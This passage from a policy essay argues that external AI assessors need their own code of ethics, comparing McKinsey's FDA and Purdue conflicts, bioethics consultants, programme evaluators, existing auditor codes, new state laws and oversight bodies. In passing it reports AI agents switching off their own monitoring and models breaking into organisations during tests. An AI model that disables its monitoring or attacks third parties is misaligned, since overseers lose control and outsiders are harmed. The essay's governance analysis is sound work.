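McKinsey's work on opioids is a test case for relying on the firm. Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, hired McKinsey for 75 projects between 2004 and 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates Purdue's drugs, paid McKinsey more than $140 million between 2008 and 2022. At least 22 consultants worked for both the FDA and opioid makers, according to *The Firm and the FDA* (2022), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform. In 2009, one consultant worked on a project that recommended Purdue "defend against strict treatment by the FDA" in a safety programme for opioids. Two years later, McKinsey assigned the same person to help define the role of an FDA office that oversaw parts of that programme.

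The best-documented episode concerns Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring the safety of medical products. In March 2014, McKinsey told the FDA that consultants who served the agency would not move to a "competitively sensitive project" for a significant period, typically two years. The FDA then paid McKinsey about $5.1 million to assess Sentinel.

According to the Justice Department's *Agreed Statement of Facts* (2024), which McKinsey signed, one of the assessment's leaders met Purdue's head of research in December 2015, during the assessment, to discuss a possible new drug that Sentinel would have monitored. In May 2016, a consultant suggested offering Purdue a colleague's knowledge of Sentinel because it would be very "useful for them in opioids". In January 2018, about four months after the FDA received the final assessment, a consultant who had co-led it was at Purdue's headquarters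 advising on cost cuts. McKinsey did not tell the FDA about any of this.

McKinsey admits these facts but maintains that the Purdue projects were not competitively sensitive. In the *Settlement Agreement*, the Justice Department contends that McKinsey knowingly misled the FDA, and McKinsey does not admit liability. The settlement was part of a $650 million resolution in December 2024 that mainly concerned McKinsey's advice on selling OxyContin and a senior partner's destruction of documents. In its *Statement on report by the US House Committee on Oversight and Reform* (2022), McKinsey had described its FDA work as administrative and operational, and said that it never advised the agency on regulatory decisions or specific drugs.

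If that is right, the harm to the FDA may have been small, and the agreed facts do not establish that McKinsey's advice was slanted. But McKinsey still had a conflict of interest by Davis's definition, because it advised the FDA while having a stake in pleasing another client, a company the FDA regulated. The FDA did not know about the conflict, so it could not take it into account.

McKinsey already had a good rule in its written policy on government work, which was to consider whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the firm's impartiality. This is close to the accountants' test. The same policy required staff to limit disclosures to what was "absolutely necessary". Many of the FDA contracts also required McKinsey to disclose conflicts. But the FDA relied on its contractors to report them, and it told senators that it learned about the opioid clients from the media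 in early 2021.

The institute's code would not have prevented this, because it does not bind firms that haven't joined. A consultant who belonged to the institute would have had to tell the FDA about Purdue at once. They might also have owed Purdue confidentiality, and the code gives no procedure for resolving a conflict between the two duties. A sensible procedure would be to turn down the second client unless it agrees to disclosure.

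Bower's principle of putting the client first does not help a firm whose clients want opposite things. American lawyers generally need written consent from both clients before they act for one directly against the other. McKinsey borrowed much from law firms, but it told the FDA that its long-standing policy was to serve clients with potentially conflicting interests. The principle also leaves out the public, since people who became addicted to OxyContin were not McKinsey's clients.

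Stronger outside checks came only after the criminal investigation. The Justice Department announced a five-year agreement under which an independent expert reviews McKinsey's systems and a sample of its projects, including the advice it gave. Tillipman (2022), a specialist in government procurement, testified to Congress that the federal rules on contractors' conflicts of interest had long needed to be updated and clarified.

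AI assessors already work with both regulators and developers. METR advises a regulator, the European AI Office, but its position is much better than McKinsey's was because it discloses the contract and takes no fees from developers. Accenture advises governments and has large commercial partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. A code should require any assessor who works for a regulator to disclose every tie to a developer to that regulator without being asked.

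### Healthcare ethics consulting

Suppose the head of an intensive-care unit is under pressure to shorten patients' stays, and asks the hospital's ethics consultant about a patient who would do better by staying longer. The hospital employs them both. The consultant may be a nurse who is not caring for this patient, or a lawyer who represents nobody in the case. The code of her original profession explains what she owes a patient or client, but she has neither in the usual sense. Her colleagues on the ethics committee may follow other codes.

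This is roughly why consultants wanted their own code. Anita Tarzian and colleagues, who described its development in 2015, wrote that consultants had been looking for guidance on their special relationships with the people they serve. They also pointed to the variety of consultants' duties and the lack of educational standards and accountability, according to Yarmolinsky (2016), in *Ethics for Ethicists?*

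The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) was slow to adopt a code of ethics. In 1998 its first guide to consultants' skills opposed turning the field into a profession, largely because members came from so many disciplines. In 2005 Robert Baker argued that bioethics should "assert its integrity and independence" by drafting a code, and ASBH formed a committee to write one for all bioethicists. A new committee in 2009 had the narrower task of writing a code for people who advise on healthcare cases, and ASBH published the code in 2014.

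Limiting the code to consultants made sense because a professor who writes about cloning has no patient to protect or hospital to please. A code covering both jobs would have been vaguer about each. A code for everyone who works on AI safety would have the same weakness, because a researcher employed by a developer and an outside assessor face different pressures.

The ASBH code has seven headings:

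- be competent
- preserve integrity
- manage conflicts of interest and obligation
- respect privacy and maintain confidentiality
- contribute to the field
- communicate responsibly
- promote just health care

The code's third heading covers conflicts that arise from personal interests or between duties, and the suggested remedies are avoiding the conflict, stepping aside or disclosing it. Yarmolinsky calls the hospital's role "the elephant in the room". The code sets out how a consultant should handle pressure from her employer but includes no instruction for the employer to stop. Yarmolinsky therefore wants ASBH to influence hospitals' policies, perhaps with guidelines for administrators. Assessors could similarly attach template contract terms for developers to their code of ethics.

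ASBH says the code does not address enforcement. Yarmolinsky considers this a serious limitation, since a code that stays symbolic may lose its relevance. ASBH was already piloting a way to certify individual consultants, and in 2018 it introduced a certification exam, though consultants can still work without certification.

Some bioethicists opposed the whole project, including Alan Regenberg and Debra Mathews, who in 2005 urged colleagues to resist "the tide of professionalization" and value the field's diversity. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers have useful discussions because they think differently, and common entry requirements could make them more alike. Christopher Meyers argued for adopting a code without making the field a profession. His position suits AI assessors for now, because they could agree on conduct without first deciding which degree an assessor needs. Others asked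 whether professional standards should apply to individuals or to institutions. In AI assessment, the organisation signs the contract and its staff make the judgements, so a code would have to cover both.

### Programme evaluation

A government department that runs a training scheme often chooses and pays the scheme's evaluator. If the evaluator finds that the scheme made no difference, the department may lose its budget and the evaluator may lose a client.

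The American Evaluation Association (AEA) formed in 1986 from two older societies. One of them had its own standards, but the new association adopted none. In 1992 its board appointed a committee under Peter Rossi to consider the matter, and then a task force to draft general principles rather than specific standards of practice. William Shadish led the task force, and its other members were Dianna Newman, Mary Ann Scheirer and Chris Wye. They sent a draft to every member of the association, held three sessions at the annual conference and reported in 1994.

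The 2004 revision of the American Evaluation Association's *Guiding Principles for Evaluators* gives several reasons for having such a document: it should guide everyday practice, tell clients and the public what they can expect from evaluators, introduce newcomers to the profession and stimulate discussion. Evaluators had different training and even disagreed about what evaluation was for, so their original disciplines could not supply common principles. The principles were not meant to replace those disciplines' standards.

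Protection from clients is not among the stated purposes, but evaluators clearly needed it. In a survey of AEA members that Michael Morris and Robin Cohn published in 1993, nearly two-thirds of respondents said they had faced ethical problems in their work. Several clauses of the 2004 version help an evaluator resist pressure:

- Evaluators disclose conflicts of interest before they accept the work, and describe them in the report if they go ahead.
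- They disclose who paid for the evaluation and who asked for it.
- They record every change to the agreed plan and the reason for it.
- If a procedure is likely to mislead and the client will not change it, they decline the work. Where that is not feasible, they might attach a dissenting letter or refuse to sign the report.
- Within reasonable limits, they try to prevent or correct other people's misuse of their work.

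These clauses are written for reports that people other than the client will read, so they suit AI assessors better than most of the rules in the accountants', engineers' and security testers' codes. The third clause would have required SecureBio to record that OpenAI cut its time from five days to four, and to tell important stakeholders if this significantly affected the results.

The principles give weaker guidance on dangers to the public. They include the rule that "clear threats to the public good should never be ignored", but they also require evaluators to honour promises of confidentiality. When the client's interests conflict with others', the evaluator should discuss this with those involved, consider whether to continue and explain any resulting limitations. An AI assessor who found that agents could switch off their own monitoring would know from these principles that staying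 silent was wrong, but would have no guidance on whom to tell or when.

The American Evaluation Association's principles carry no penalties, and the association states that the illustrations under each principle are not rules for sanctioning violators. It has relied on review and education instead. It received 413 responses to a survey of members before revising the principles in 2004, and later produced a workshop course, described in its *Guiding Principles Training Package*.

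In 2013, Morris and Brenda Clark reported that 42% of the AEA members who answered their survey had felt pressure to misrepresent findings. This suggests that clients kept asking for favourable reports even after evaluators had written down that they should refuse. It does not show that the principles failed, because the survey did not measure how many evaluators gave in. The figure may also be inflated, since people with a bad experience may have been keener to reply.

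The current version of the American Evaluation Association's *Guiding Principles For Evaluators* covers the ethical conduct of the evaluator and leaves the quality of the evaluation to separate standards. AI assessors could likewise keep a code of ethics separate from AEF-1.

### Motives that critics suspect

The stated reasons for these codes are respectable, but occupations also have selfish reasons to write them, and the historical record supports some suspicions of self-interest.

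Status is the most openly stated of these motives. Yarmolinsky describes codes as part of how an occupation establishes itself and explains why people should trust it. The AEA's mission includes promoting evaluation as a profession. CMC-Canada's *History Of ICMCA* reports that the largest accounting firms and consultancies in Canada agreed in 1963 that they had much to gain by working together to "build and standardize the emerging profession".

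The desire for status is not a good objection to a code, because respected evaluators are harder to bully, which benefits readers. But evaluators should have to accept new obligations in return for that respect. The British association's early members gave up advertising and had to employ qualified staff, while later members could use the association's name on easier terms. If a code for AI assessors required only what METR, Apollo and SecureBio already do, it would raise their standing without changing their conduct.

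A more serious suspicion is that the codes were meant to avoid regulation, and it fits consulting best. McKenna's account suggests that consultants wanted a profession's prestige without its liability. He contrasts accountants, who could be held responsible after Enron collapsed, with consultants, who faced no comparable consequences even though they may have suggested the ideas behind such disasters. Hospital ethicists, who complained of too little accountability, and programme evaluators show less sign of this motive.

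AI assessors have more reason to write a code before lawmakers set rules for them, because Illinois will require audits of large developers and California is creating a registry of auditors. Lawmakers might copy a good code, but they might also take a weak one as proof that the field can regulate itself. Assessors could reduce that risk by listing the problems their code cannot solve, starting with the fact that developers choose their own assessors.

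Codes can also keep out rivals. Yarmolinsky cites the American Medical Association's 1847 code, which was part of a strategy to separate scientifically trained doctors from charlatans. Excluding charlatans probably helped patients as well as doctors. In Britain, the consultancies' association at first turned away accounting firms, including Arthur Andersen, and accounting firms then supported the creation of the rival institute.

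A recent proposal for programme evaluators has the same difficulty. Demetrikopoulos (2025) noticed that the AEA's principles do not explicitly address how evaluators should treat each other, and drafted a code that does. Under this code, evaluators who review a colleague's work would have to keep what they learn about the colleague's practices confidential. A similar rule for AI assessors would make it easier for them to open their work to outside review. But evaluators also could not seek contracts for work "promised or in progress by other evaluators". In AI assessment, that rule could stop a strict assessor from offering to replace a lenient one.

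The same suspicion applies to the AI evaluators' open letter. Its ban on other significant business with developers would exclude Accenture, a much larger competitor, and so protect the signatories' organisations as well as the public.

Such a rule is easier to defend if an excluded firm can meet it by removing the danger that justifies it. Accenture could comply by giving up its sales partnerships, and readers would then have one less reason to doubt its reports. The British association's five-year requirement was harder to defend, because a new firm could only wait, however good its work was. Requiring AI assessors to have a computer science degree would be harder still to defend, since it would exclude the biologists who understand the most dangerous tests.

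### Which conditions hold for AI assessors

| | Management consultants | Healthcare ethics consultants | Programme evaluators | AI assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who engages them** | The organisation that wants advice | Often the hospital whose decisions they advise on | Often the body that runs or funds the programme | The developer under assessment |
| **Who else depends on their work** | Usually few outsiders | Patients and families | Taxpayers and people in the programme | Customers, governments and the public |
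| **Where they work** | Mostly large firms | Mostly hospitals | Universities, agencies, firms and private practice | Small non-profits, with large consultancies arriving |
| **Main obstacle to honest work** | Loyalty to several clients | Pressure from the employer | Pressure over findings | Control of access as well as pressure over findings |

The main reason for AI assessors to have a separate code is the same as it was for ethicists and programme evaluators. AI assessors come from machine learning, biology, security and policy, and none of those fields has a code for people a company invites in to reach conclusions for the public. Management consultants had a weaker case, because most of their advice is for the client who asked for it. But client-centred rules were not enough when consultants advised a regulator on public safety.

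In other ways AI assessors are worse off than all three. Programme evaluators can often interview the people who took a training course, but an AI assessor can rarely study an unreleased model without the developer's permission. An AI assessor who declines a bad assignment therefore loses more, and the public is left with less information. Ethics consultants can often speak to the patient or family who will live with the decision, whereas the people a model might harm are usually unknown. None of the three older codes covers a test that could break into a stranger's computer or produce instructions for a weapon.

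Agreement is easier because the field is small. The AEA needed a postal draft, conference sessions and a vote, but AI assessors could consult nearly everyone in the occupation within weeks. But a code that a dozen organisations wrote for themselves would attract Bak-Coleman's criticism, because many of them share funders and board members. The organisations could invite people who rely on assessments, such as hospital buyers and insurers, to help write it.

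Small non-profits still do much of the specialist work in AI assessment, so assessors can set a strict rule on independence before large firms employ most of them. In Britain, consultants' professional bodies had strict rules early on, but McKinsey could ignore them because clients hired it anyway. Accenture could ignore a code for AI assessors in the same way, unless the people who rely on assessments refuse reports from assessors who have not accepted it.

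## Codes already written for AI assessors, and who could enforce them

Some AI assessors already have written rules. ForHumanity, an American charity, has a code of ethics for the auditors it certifies. The AI Evaluator Forum has a standard for independent evaluations, and an international standard covers companies that certify how other organisations manage AI. These rules differ in whom they bind and what happens when someone breaks them.

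### ForHumanity's code

ForHumanity trains people to audit AI systems against its own criteria, which mainly concern systems that process personal data. A committee chaired by Joshua Bucheli wrote the *ForHumanity Certified Auditors (FHCA) Code of Ethics*, which auditors must agree to before they can be certified. The 2022 edition binds auditors individually, so they keep their duties when they change employers. It also binds firms that use ForHumanity's criteria, through a licence agreement.

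The code has five principles. One requires auditors to "uphold the interests of humanity above all else", even against the organisation they are auditing. The others are trust, independence and objectivity, confidentiality and privacy, and professionalism.

The rules on conflicts of interest are more specific. Auditors may not help an organisation prepare for an audit and then audit it within the same 12 months. They may not accept a fee that depends on a favourable opinion, pay for referrals, lobby for the organisation or audit it if a close relative is one of its directors. They must report owning shares in it or having recently worked there. The code also borrows the accountants' five threats and requires auditors to step aside if a threat prevents them from being objective. It recognises that pressure can also come from an organisation's opponents, who may want an auditor to fail it unfairly.

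These rules would not clearly settle the Accenture case. The code counts promoting the audited organisation as a threat, but describes it as something the individual auditor does. An evaluator at Faculty who never sells Claude could argue that the threat does not apply to her, even though her employer sells it.

ForHumanity's code is also unclear about whether auditors may disclose grave findings. Auditors must protect confidential information unless this conflicts with their other duties, which seems to permit a warning when the public is in danger. But the detailed instructions forbid disclosure to third parties unless audit procedures and the law require it. Auditors are to report unethical conduct to "relevant authorities", and the examples given are supervisors, ethics officers, certifying or accrediting bodies and ForHumanity's own committee. An auditor who found that a developer's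 agents could switch off their monitoring could usefully ask the committee for advice, but might still not know whether she could warn a regulator.

In one of the code's worked examples, an organisation uses a loophole to meet every criterion while still doing the damage the audit was supposed to prevent. The auditor has to report that it complies, and the loophole goes to the committee, which may close it later. This makes some sense, because it would be unfair to the client if the auditor made up new criteria during the audit. But in the meantime people who rely on the certificate learn nothing about the damage, which is hard to reconcile with putting humanity first. In frontier AI, where a developer may have written the criterion itself, the auditor should report both that the company met the criterion and that the criterion did not cover the danger.

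ForHumanity's ethics committee can warn, publicly censure or suspend auditors who break its code, and can bar them permanently if the board confirms the decision. Firms can lose their licences, and the directors of a permanently barred firm may not run another licensed firm. ForHumanity publishes the sanctions on its website. Auditors who see a colleague break the code should point it out, give the colleague a few days to admit it and then tell the committee.

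The code came out of audits with fixed criteria, and it gives no guidance on running dangerous tests, handling dangerous results or negotiating access to an unreleased model. Its list of inappropriate behaviour includes being disrespectful to audited organisations and failing to interpret their views charitably. A developer could use these rules to complain about a harsh but accurate report, so a code for frontier assessors would need an exception for truthful criticism.

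### AEF-1 and the September letter

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations, on 4 December 2025 (Transluce, *Governance*). Transluce founded the Forum, and Transluce's head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs it. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. It applies to an evaluation and the organisation that runs it, so an evaluator who moves to an organisation that has not adopted AEF-1 is no longer bound by it.

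Unlike ForHumanity's code, AEF-1 suits frontier AI. Adan and colleagues note that it was designed for outside evaluations of developers' systems and was an imperfect fit for some of the African projects they studied. It is most clearly useful in a case like SecureBio's. Because AEF-1 gives the time an evaluation often needs, readers could see that four business days was short.

SecureBio follows AEF-1 and adds its own rules. It keeps some test tasks private, and it does not let developers redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. Evaluators can therefore treat AEF-1 as a minimum, as its title suggests.

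Bak-Coleman thinks the minimum is too low. He points out that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his hypothetical case, the developer offers the evaluator a job at four times the evaluator's current salary while the evaluation is under way. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the developer, but it does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. He also considers AEF-1 too lenient about family, friends and colleagues.

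Most of these gaps would be easy to close. ForHumanity already makes auditors report recent employment, and the Forum could add job offers and consulting to its checklist. Stosz and colleagues recommend that people stay out of an evaluation if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in the developer, and Kalkar and colleagues endorse this rule. It would also need to cover immediate family members' jobs at the developer, such as a husband's job on its safety team.

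Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1 for not requiring disclosure of donors' stakes in AI companies, which could be fixed by adding that requirement to the checklist. He also objects that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence an evaluator. This is harder to answer, because the developer controls access and a checklist for evaluators cannot change that.

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter added conditions for embedded assessment. Besides the rules on ownership and payment, the Forum wants evaluators to have full editorial control and to be open about their methods, findings, access and the terms of the evaluation. It also asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and encourage them to share where their conclusions differ from each other's or from those of company employees.

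The last request deserves a place in a code. Suppose an embedded team concludes that AI has doubled the speed of a developer's research, while the developer's engineers estimate a 30% increase. Readers who see both figures, with the reasons for each, learn how uncertain the answer is, which they couldn't tell from a single agreed figure.

However, the letter is a weak source of duties. It mostly sets out what companies should do, and the signatories, now more than 200 by Transluce's count, signed as individuals, so it would not commit an organisation to anything even if its entire staff signed.

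### The standard for certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is for companies that certify AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control how it uses or develops AI. The certifier checks it against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

ISO/IEC 42006 builds on a general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which forbids them from selling consultancy on management systems. A person who has advised a client on its system must normally wait two years before auditing it. National accreditation bodies, which are outside the relationship between certifier and client, enforce these rules by checking the certifiers. Neither ForHumanity's code nor AEF-1 has an equally well-established outside check.

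But the certificate shows only that a company has a suitable process for managing risks, while METR and SecureBio try to answer different questions. A company with a good process can still build a dangerous model. Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, more than a year before its models broke into three organisations during tests. The certifier may still have done its job well, because that job did not include assessing whether Claude would attack a third party's website.

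| | ForHumanity's code | AEF-1 | ISO/IEC 42006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom it binds** | Certified individuals and licensed firms | Organisations that choose to adopt it | Certification companies that seek accreditation |
| **Written for frontier models** | No | Yes | No |
| **Strongest feature** | Public sanctions that follow a person between jobs | Conditions for time, access and disclosure | Regular checks by an outside body |
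| **Main gaps for frontier AI** | Dangerous tests and results; unclear on warning the public | Recent and pending jobs; donors' stakes; future access | How a particular model behaves |

An assessor could follow all three codes, but they don't cover most of what went wrong in the summer of 2026. None was written to settle whom an assessor should tell, and how soon, when a test harms someone who wasn't involved in it.

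### What practitioners think of becoming a profession

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) draws on interviews with 15 people who audit AI, evaluate models, write technical standards or run training and certification. It uses "assurance" to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. Professionalising assurance could mean training and certification, codes of conduct, membership bodies and standard practices. Groves works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and her co-authors were at the Center for Democracy and Technology, which belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum.

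The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance exists to check claims about performance and risk, and that practitioners need technical and legal knowledge and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each practitioners need and who should certify them. Some welcomed technical standards as a way to make the work clearer and more consistent, while others had found that standards narrowed what they could examine. Several doubted that certification would make practice more uniform or effective.

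Groves and colleagues recommend certification in separate tracks, because a person who audits banks' AI systems needs different knowledge from one who audits social media. The same reasoning would support separate tracks for biological risk and for monitoring AI agents. They also recommend that the industry develop strong professional norms and an ethical culture alongside its formal standards.

They also make the riskier recommendation that standards and training should show how assurance serves clients' business priorities as well as accountability, partly because governments had lost interest in regulation by mid-2025. Companies will buy more assessments if these help them sell products, but an assessor hired to help with sales has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. The law has also changed since then, so assessors depend less on persuading clients.

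Fifteen interviews can show what practitioners disagree about, but not how common each view is. People who train or certify auditors would benefit from compulsory certificates, so the interviewees' doubts about certification are more persuasive than their support for it.

In the report, Groves and colleagues call an assessment "third-party" if the assessor has no contract with the company it examines, and "second-party" if it has one, though they accept that the distinction is often unclear. An embedded assessor has to sign an agreement with the developer, so by this definition nearly all the "third-party" evaluations that frontier developers announce are second-party. A code could require assessors to disclose any such contract and its main terms, which would give readers more information than either label.

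*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a later interview study by Fathom, similarly calls for codes of conduct, standards of practice, accreditation and clear liability rules. Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, said he would build accreditation first, because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Fathom, which promotes independent verification, claims that AI assurance does not yet have an equivalent of financial auditors' independence rules. This overstates the gap, given ForHumanity's code, but no set of rules covers the whole field.

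### What the law asks of assessors

Lawmakers have started to include assessors in statutes. Kalkar and colleagues reviewed American laws and bills on what they call independent verification organisations, licensed expert bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set criteria. The table below includes the main laws and bills, along with the European Union's code for developers.

| Law or proposal | What it provides | What it asks of the assessor |
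|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories have outsiders evaluate their most capable models, with some exceptions | To be "adequately qualified" and independent |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers undergo an annual audit from 2028 | To be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies |
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | A state agency designates verification organisations, but developers need not use them | "Expertise, independence, and documented methods" |
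| California AB 1405, enacted September 2026 | The state sets up a register of AI auditors | To register by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | The state picks up to five organisations for a pilot | To assess systems against risk standards set by the state |
| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress July 2026 | The largest developers undergo an assessment every six months | To hold a licence from the Department of Commerce |

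As Kalkar and colleagues summarise them, the American laws mostly set conditions on who may work as an assessor. A competent auditor with no financial ties can still agree to a misleading summary or stay silent about a danger, so assessors would need conduct rules from somewhere else for most of the problems that arise during an assessment.

The conditions also need interpreting. Read literally, the requirement of financial independence excludes any auditor who takes a fee from the developer, so Illinois would have to rely on assessors like METR, and there are too few of them. If the fee for the audit itself doesn't count, Apollo qualifies, but someone must still decide how much other business with the developer is too much. Kalkar and colleagues found that the Illinois law names no authority to designate auditors, so developers may be the first to decide who is independent enough.

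In Europe, a developer that signs the Code of Practice can go without an external evaluator if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception makes sense while the field is small, but it gives developers less reason to help the field grow. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the EU's AI Office held about what qualifications and independence to expect from evaluators. A code of ethics that assessors had already adopted would give the AI Office a standard it could cite.

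In Connecticut, a company that passes verification can obtain "evidentiary support" for use in civil lawsuits. A favourable report may therefore save the company a great deal of money in court, which will increase the pressure on assessors in borderline cases.

Kalkar and colleagues object that most of these laws concentrate on frontier developers and catastrophes. They want assessors to also examine AI where people use it, such as in schools or in screening job applicants. ForHumanity's rules suit the assessor of a recruitment tool, and AEF-1 suits the assessor of an unreleased model, but one organisation may do both jobs. A common code with an extra part for frontier work would spare it from following two sets of rules on the same conflict of interest.

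### Expulsion and loss of certification

The AI Evaluator Forum could require its members to follow a code and could expel those who break it. This would be quick to arrange and need no legislation. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, a professional group for people who audit automated systems, could do the same for its members.

Expulsion hurts an assessor only if someone outside the association cares about membership. A developer might prefer an assessor whom the Forum had expelled for being too accommodating. The Forum's twelve members would also have to judge organisations with which they share funders, directors and friends. The Forum could make its decisions credible by leaving them to a panel on which people who rely on assessments outnumber assessors.

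Losing a certificate is more serious if clients, insurers or the law require one. Certification also applies to individuals, whereas the staff of an expelled organisation can start another. But a certificate mostly shows what an auditor knows. She can get full marks in ForHumanity's ethics quizzes and still persuade herself that mixed results are reassuring.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest a better test, which forensic laboratories have used. Where feasible, a certification body would mix simulated cases into an evaluator's ordinary workload without revealing which ones are tests. For example, it could supply the records of an invented model with a hidden fault and see whether the evaluator reports the fault. This would be practical for reading transcripts or scoring answers, but much harder for an embedded assessment, because the certification body can't simulate an entire company.

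They also recommend that certificates expire unless renewed, as some privacy professionals' certificates do after two years. Permission to assess would cover only defined kinds of work, so an organisation approved to evaluate AI tutors would need separate approval to test AI systems' hacking abilities. This limit is one of the more urgent restrictions, given what happened in Irregular's tests.

### Public registers

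A register lets readers check whether an assessor exists, what it is allowed to do and whether anyone has disciplined it. It is cheap to run, and California will soon have one. For frontier AI, entries could also list each assessor's recent clients and funders, which readers find hardest to discover.

Experience with financial advisers suggests that a register is not enough. American regulators publish advisers' disciplinary records online, where customers and employers can check them. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) that about half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. Some firms seemed to specialise in hiring advisers with misconduct records.

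Many of those advisers served ordinary customers who never checked their records. A frontier developer would certainly check an assessor's record, but it might not mind a bad one. Insurers, regulators and large buyers are the most likely to act on an AI assessor's record, so a register would work best if they refused reports from anyone not in good standing on it.

### A statutory overseer

After Enron collapsed, the United States stopped relying on accountants to police themselves. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects samples of their work, and can fine them or bar them from such audits.

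Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Their oversight body would decide who qualifies as an assessor. It would also review a random sample of assessments, along with some that had high stakes or had drawn credible complaints. If a conclusion lacked support, the assessor would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. An assessor that failed seriously or repeatedly would get no new work and could lose its qualified status. The oversight body would not carry out assessments, so it would never review its own work. A separate administrator would choose the assessors and pay them with money collected from companies.

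Such a body changes a small assessor's incentive to hide a bad finding. In the earlier example, an assessor has *n* clients, each worth the same future profit, and an adverse report loses the client with probability *p*. Suppose an overseer reviews a fraction *i* of all assessments, a review uncovers a hidden finding with probability *d*, and an assessor caught this way loses its licence and therefore all *n* clients. If there is no other way of being caught, reporting the finding is more profitable than hiding it when *idn* is greater than *p*.

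With five clients and a 40% chance that an adverse report loses one, *id* has to exceed 8%. If a review uncovers half of all hidden findings, the overseer needs to review more than 16% of assessments, or about one in six. Without an overseer, the same assessor needed 17 clients before honesty was in its interest. But an assessor with only one client would need to have more than 80% of its work reviewed. This is another reason not to let developers demand exclusivity.

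Some evidence suggests that inspections help. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, comparing those the American board could inspect with those whose governments did not allow it. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways, but the result is encouraging because clients don't welcome either warning.

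An overseer would be harder to set up in AI. It would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the organisations it inspects, and would then lose staff to those organisations. Such moves have caused trouble even in accounting, which has far more people. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired staff from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to check. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty for using this information to revise its past work, and because its staff had cheated in training exams.

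The threat to remove a licence is also less believable when few others could do the work. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters. American prosecutors let it pay $456 million and avoid a trial, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared losing another large auditor so soon after Arthur Andersen's collapse. If only two teams can test a model's knowledge of biology, an overseer will hesitate to close either. It could instead replace the person responsible, make the team work under supervision or publish a criticism of the team, and reserve closure for fraud.

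Kalkar and colleagues accept that neither the standards nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. They propose starting with what an overseer can already verify, such as expertise and quality management, and adding requirements as methods improve. This is sensible, and the early requirements could include conduct rules, because an overseer can check whether an assessor disclosed a sales partnership without a mature science of evaluation.

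The proposal has a conflict of interest of its own. Its authors belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation, including Humane Intelligence, which one of them, Rumman Chowdhury, runs. Compulsory, well-funded assessments would bring these organisations more work. The case for separating payment from the choice of assessor is still strong because the Gujarat experiment supports it, but people outside the field should have the main say on how many assessments the law requires.

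### Liability

Lawsuits could discipline assessors without a new agency. A developer can already sue an assessor that breaks its contract with the developer, but developers are unlikely to complain that a report was too favorable. People who relied on the report or were harmed by the model are the ones with a reason to complain.

Courts have been reluctant to let third parties sue auditors for negligence. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on the audited accounts of a rubber importer that turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court held that the lender could sue the auditors for fraud but not for negligence, because negligence suits would expose auditors to unlimited claims from people they had never heard of. Later courts and laws have allowed more claims, but the court's worry applies even more to audits of a model with hundreds of millions of users.

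The law is mostly unsettled for AI. Fathom reports that if an AI system passed an evaluation and later caused harm, nobody knows whether the evaluator, the developer or the organisation using the system would be liable. This uncertainty may keep careful organisations out of the field. Chowdhury has called legal protection for independent evaluators one of the most useful things legislation could provide, and Brown wants insurance designed for the profession.

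A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give licensed verification organisations immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This immunity is too broad. If an assessor forgot to check whether a test network was connected to the internet, and its agents took a company's data, the company would have no claim against it because the mistake was careless but hardly wilful. The draft would also protect an assessor that praised a model without reading the transcripts.

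A narrower protection would be better. The law could stop developers from suing over an unfavourable report made honestly and with reasonable care, but leave assessors liable to third parties harmed by their tests. It could also let anyone the assessor knew would rely on a favourable report, such as an insurer named in the contract, claim damages up to a stated limit.

The limit matters because neither assessors nor insurers could pay for a catastrophe. Liability works better for smaller accidents, which an assessor can insure against. An insurer that expects to pay for an assessor's mistakes would have good reason to ask how the assessor isolates its tests, who checks its reports and whether it follows a code, and to charge more if the answers were unsatisfactory.

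## The argument for a separate code, premise by premise

The argument that external AI assessors should adopt a standalone code, written for their own occupation, has four premises:

1. Assessors keep facing moral problems that their contracts do not settle.
2. No code borrowed from another profession settles these problems, even with amendments.
3. A shared written code would change what assessors do.
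4. The benefits of such a code would exceed its costs now.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. For example, assessors might badly need guidance but still ignore it once it is written.

### Whether contracts are enough

A sceptic could say that assessors need better contracts rather than a code. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI already covers requests for access, redactions and disputes, and future contracts could cover more.

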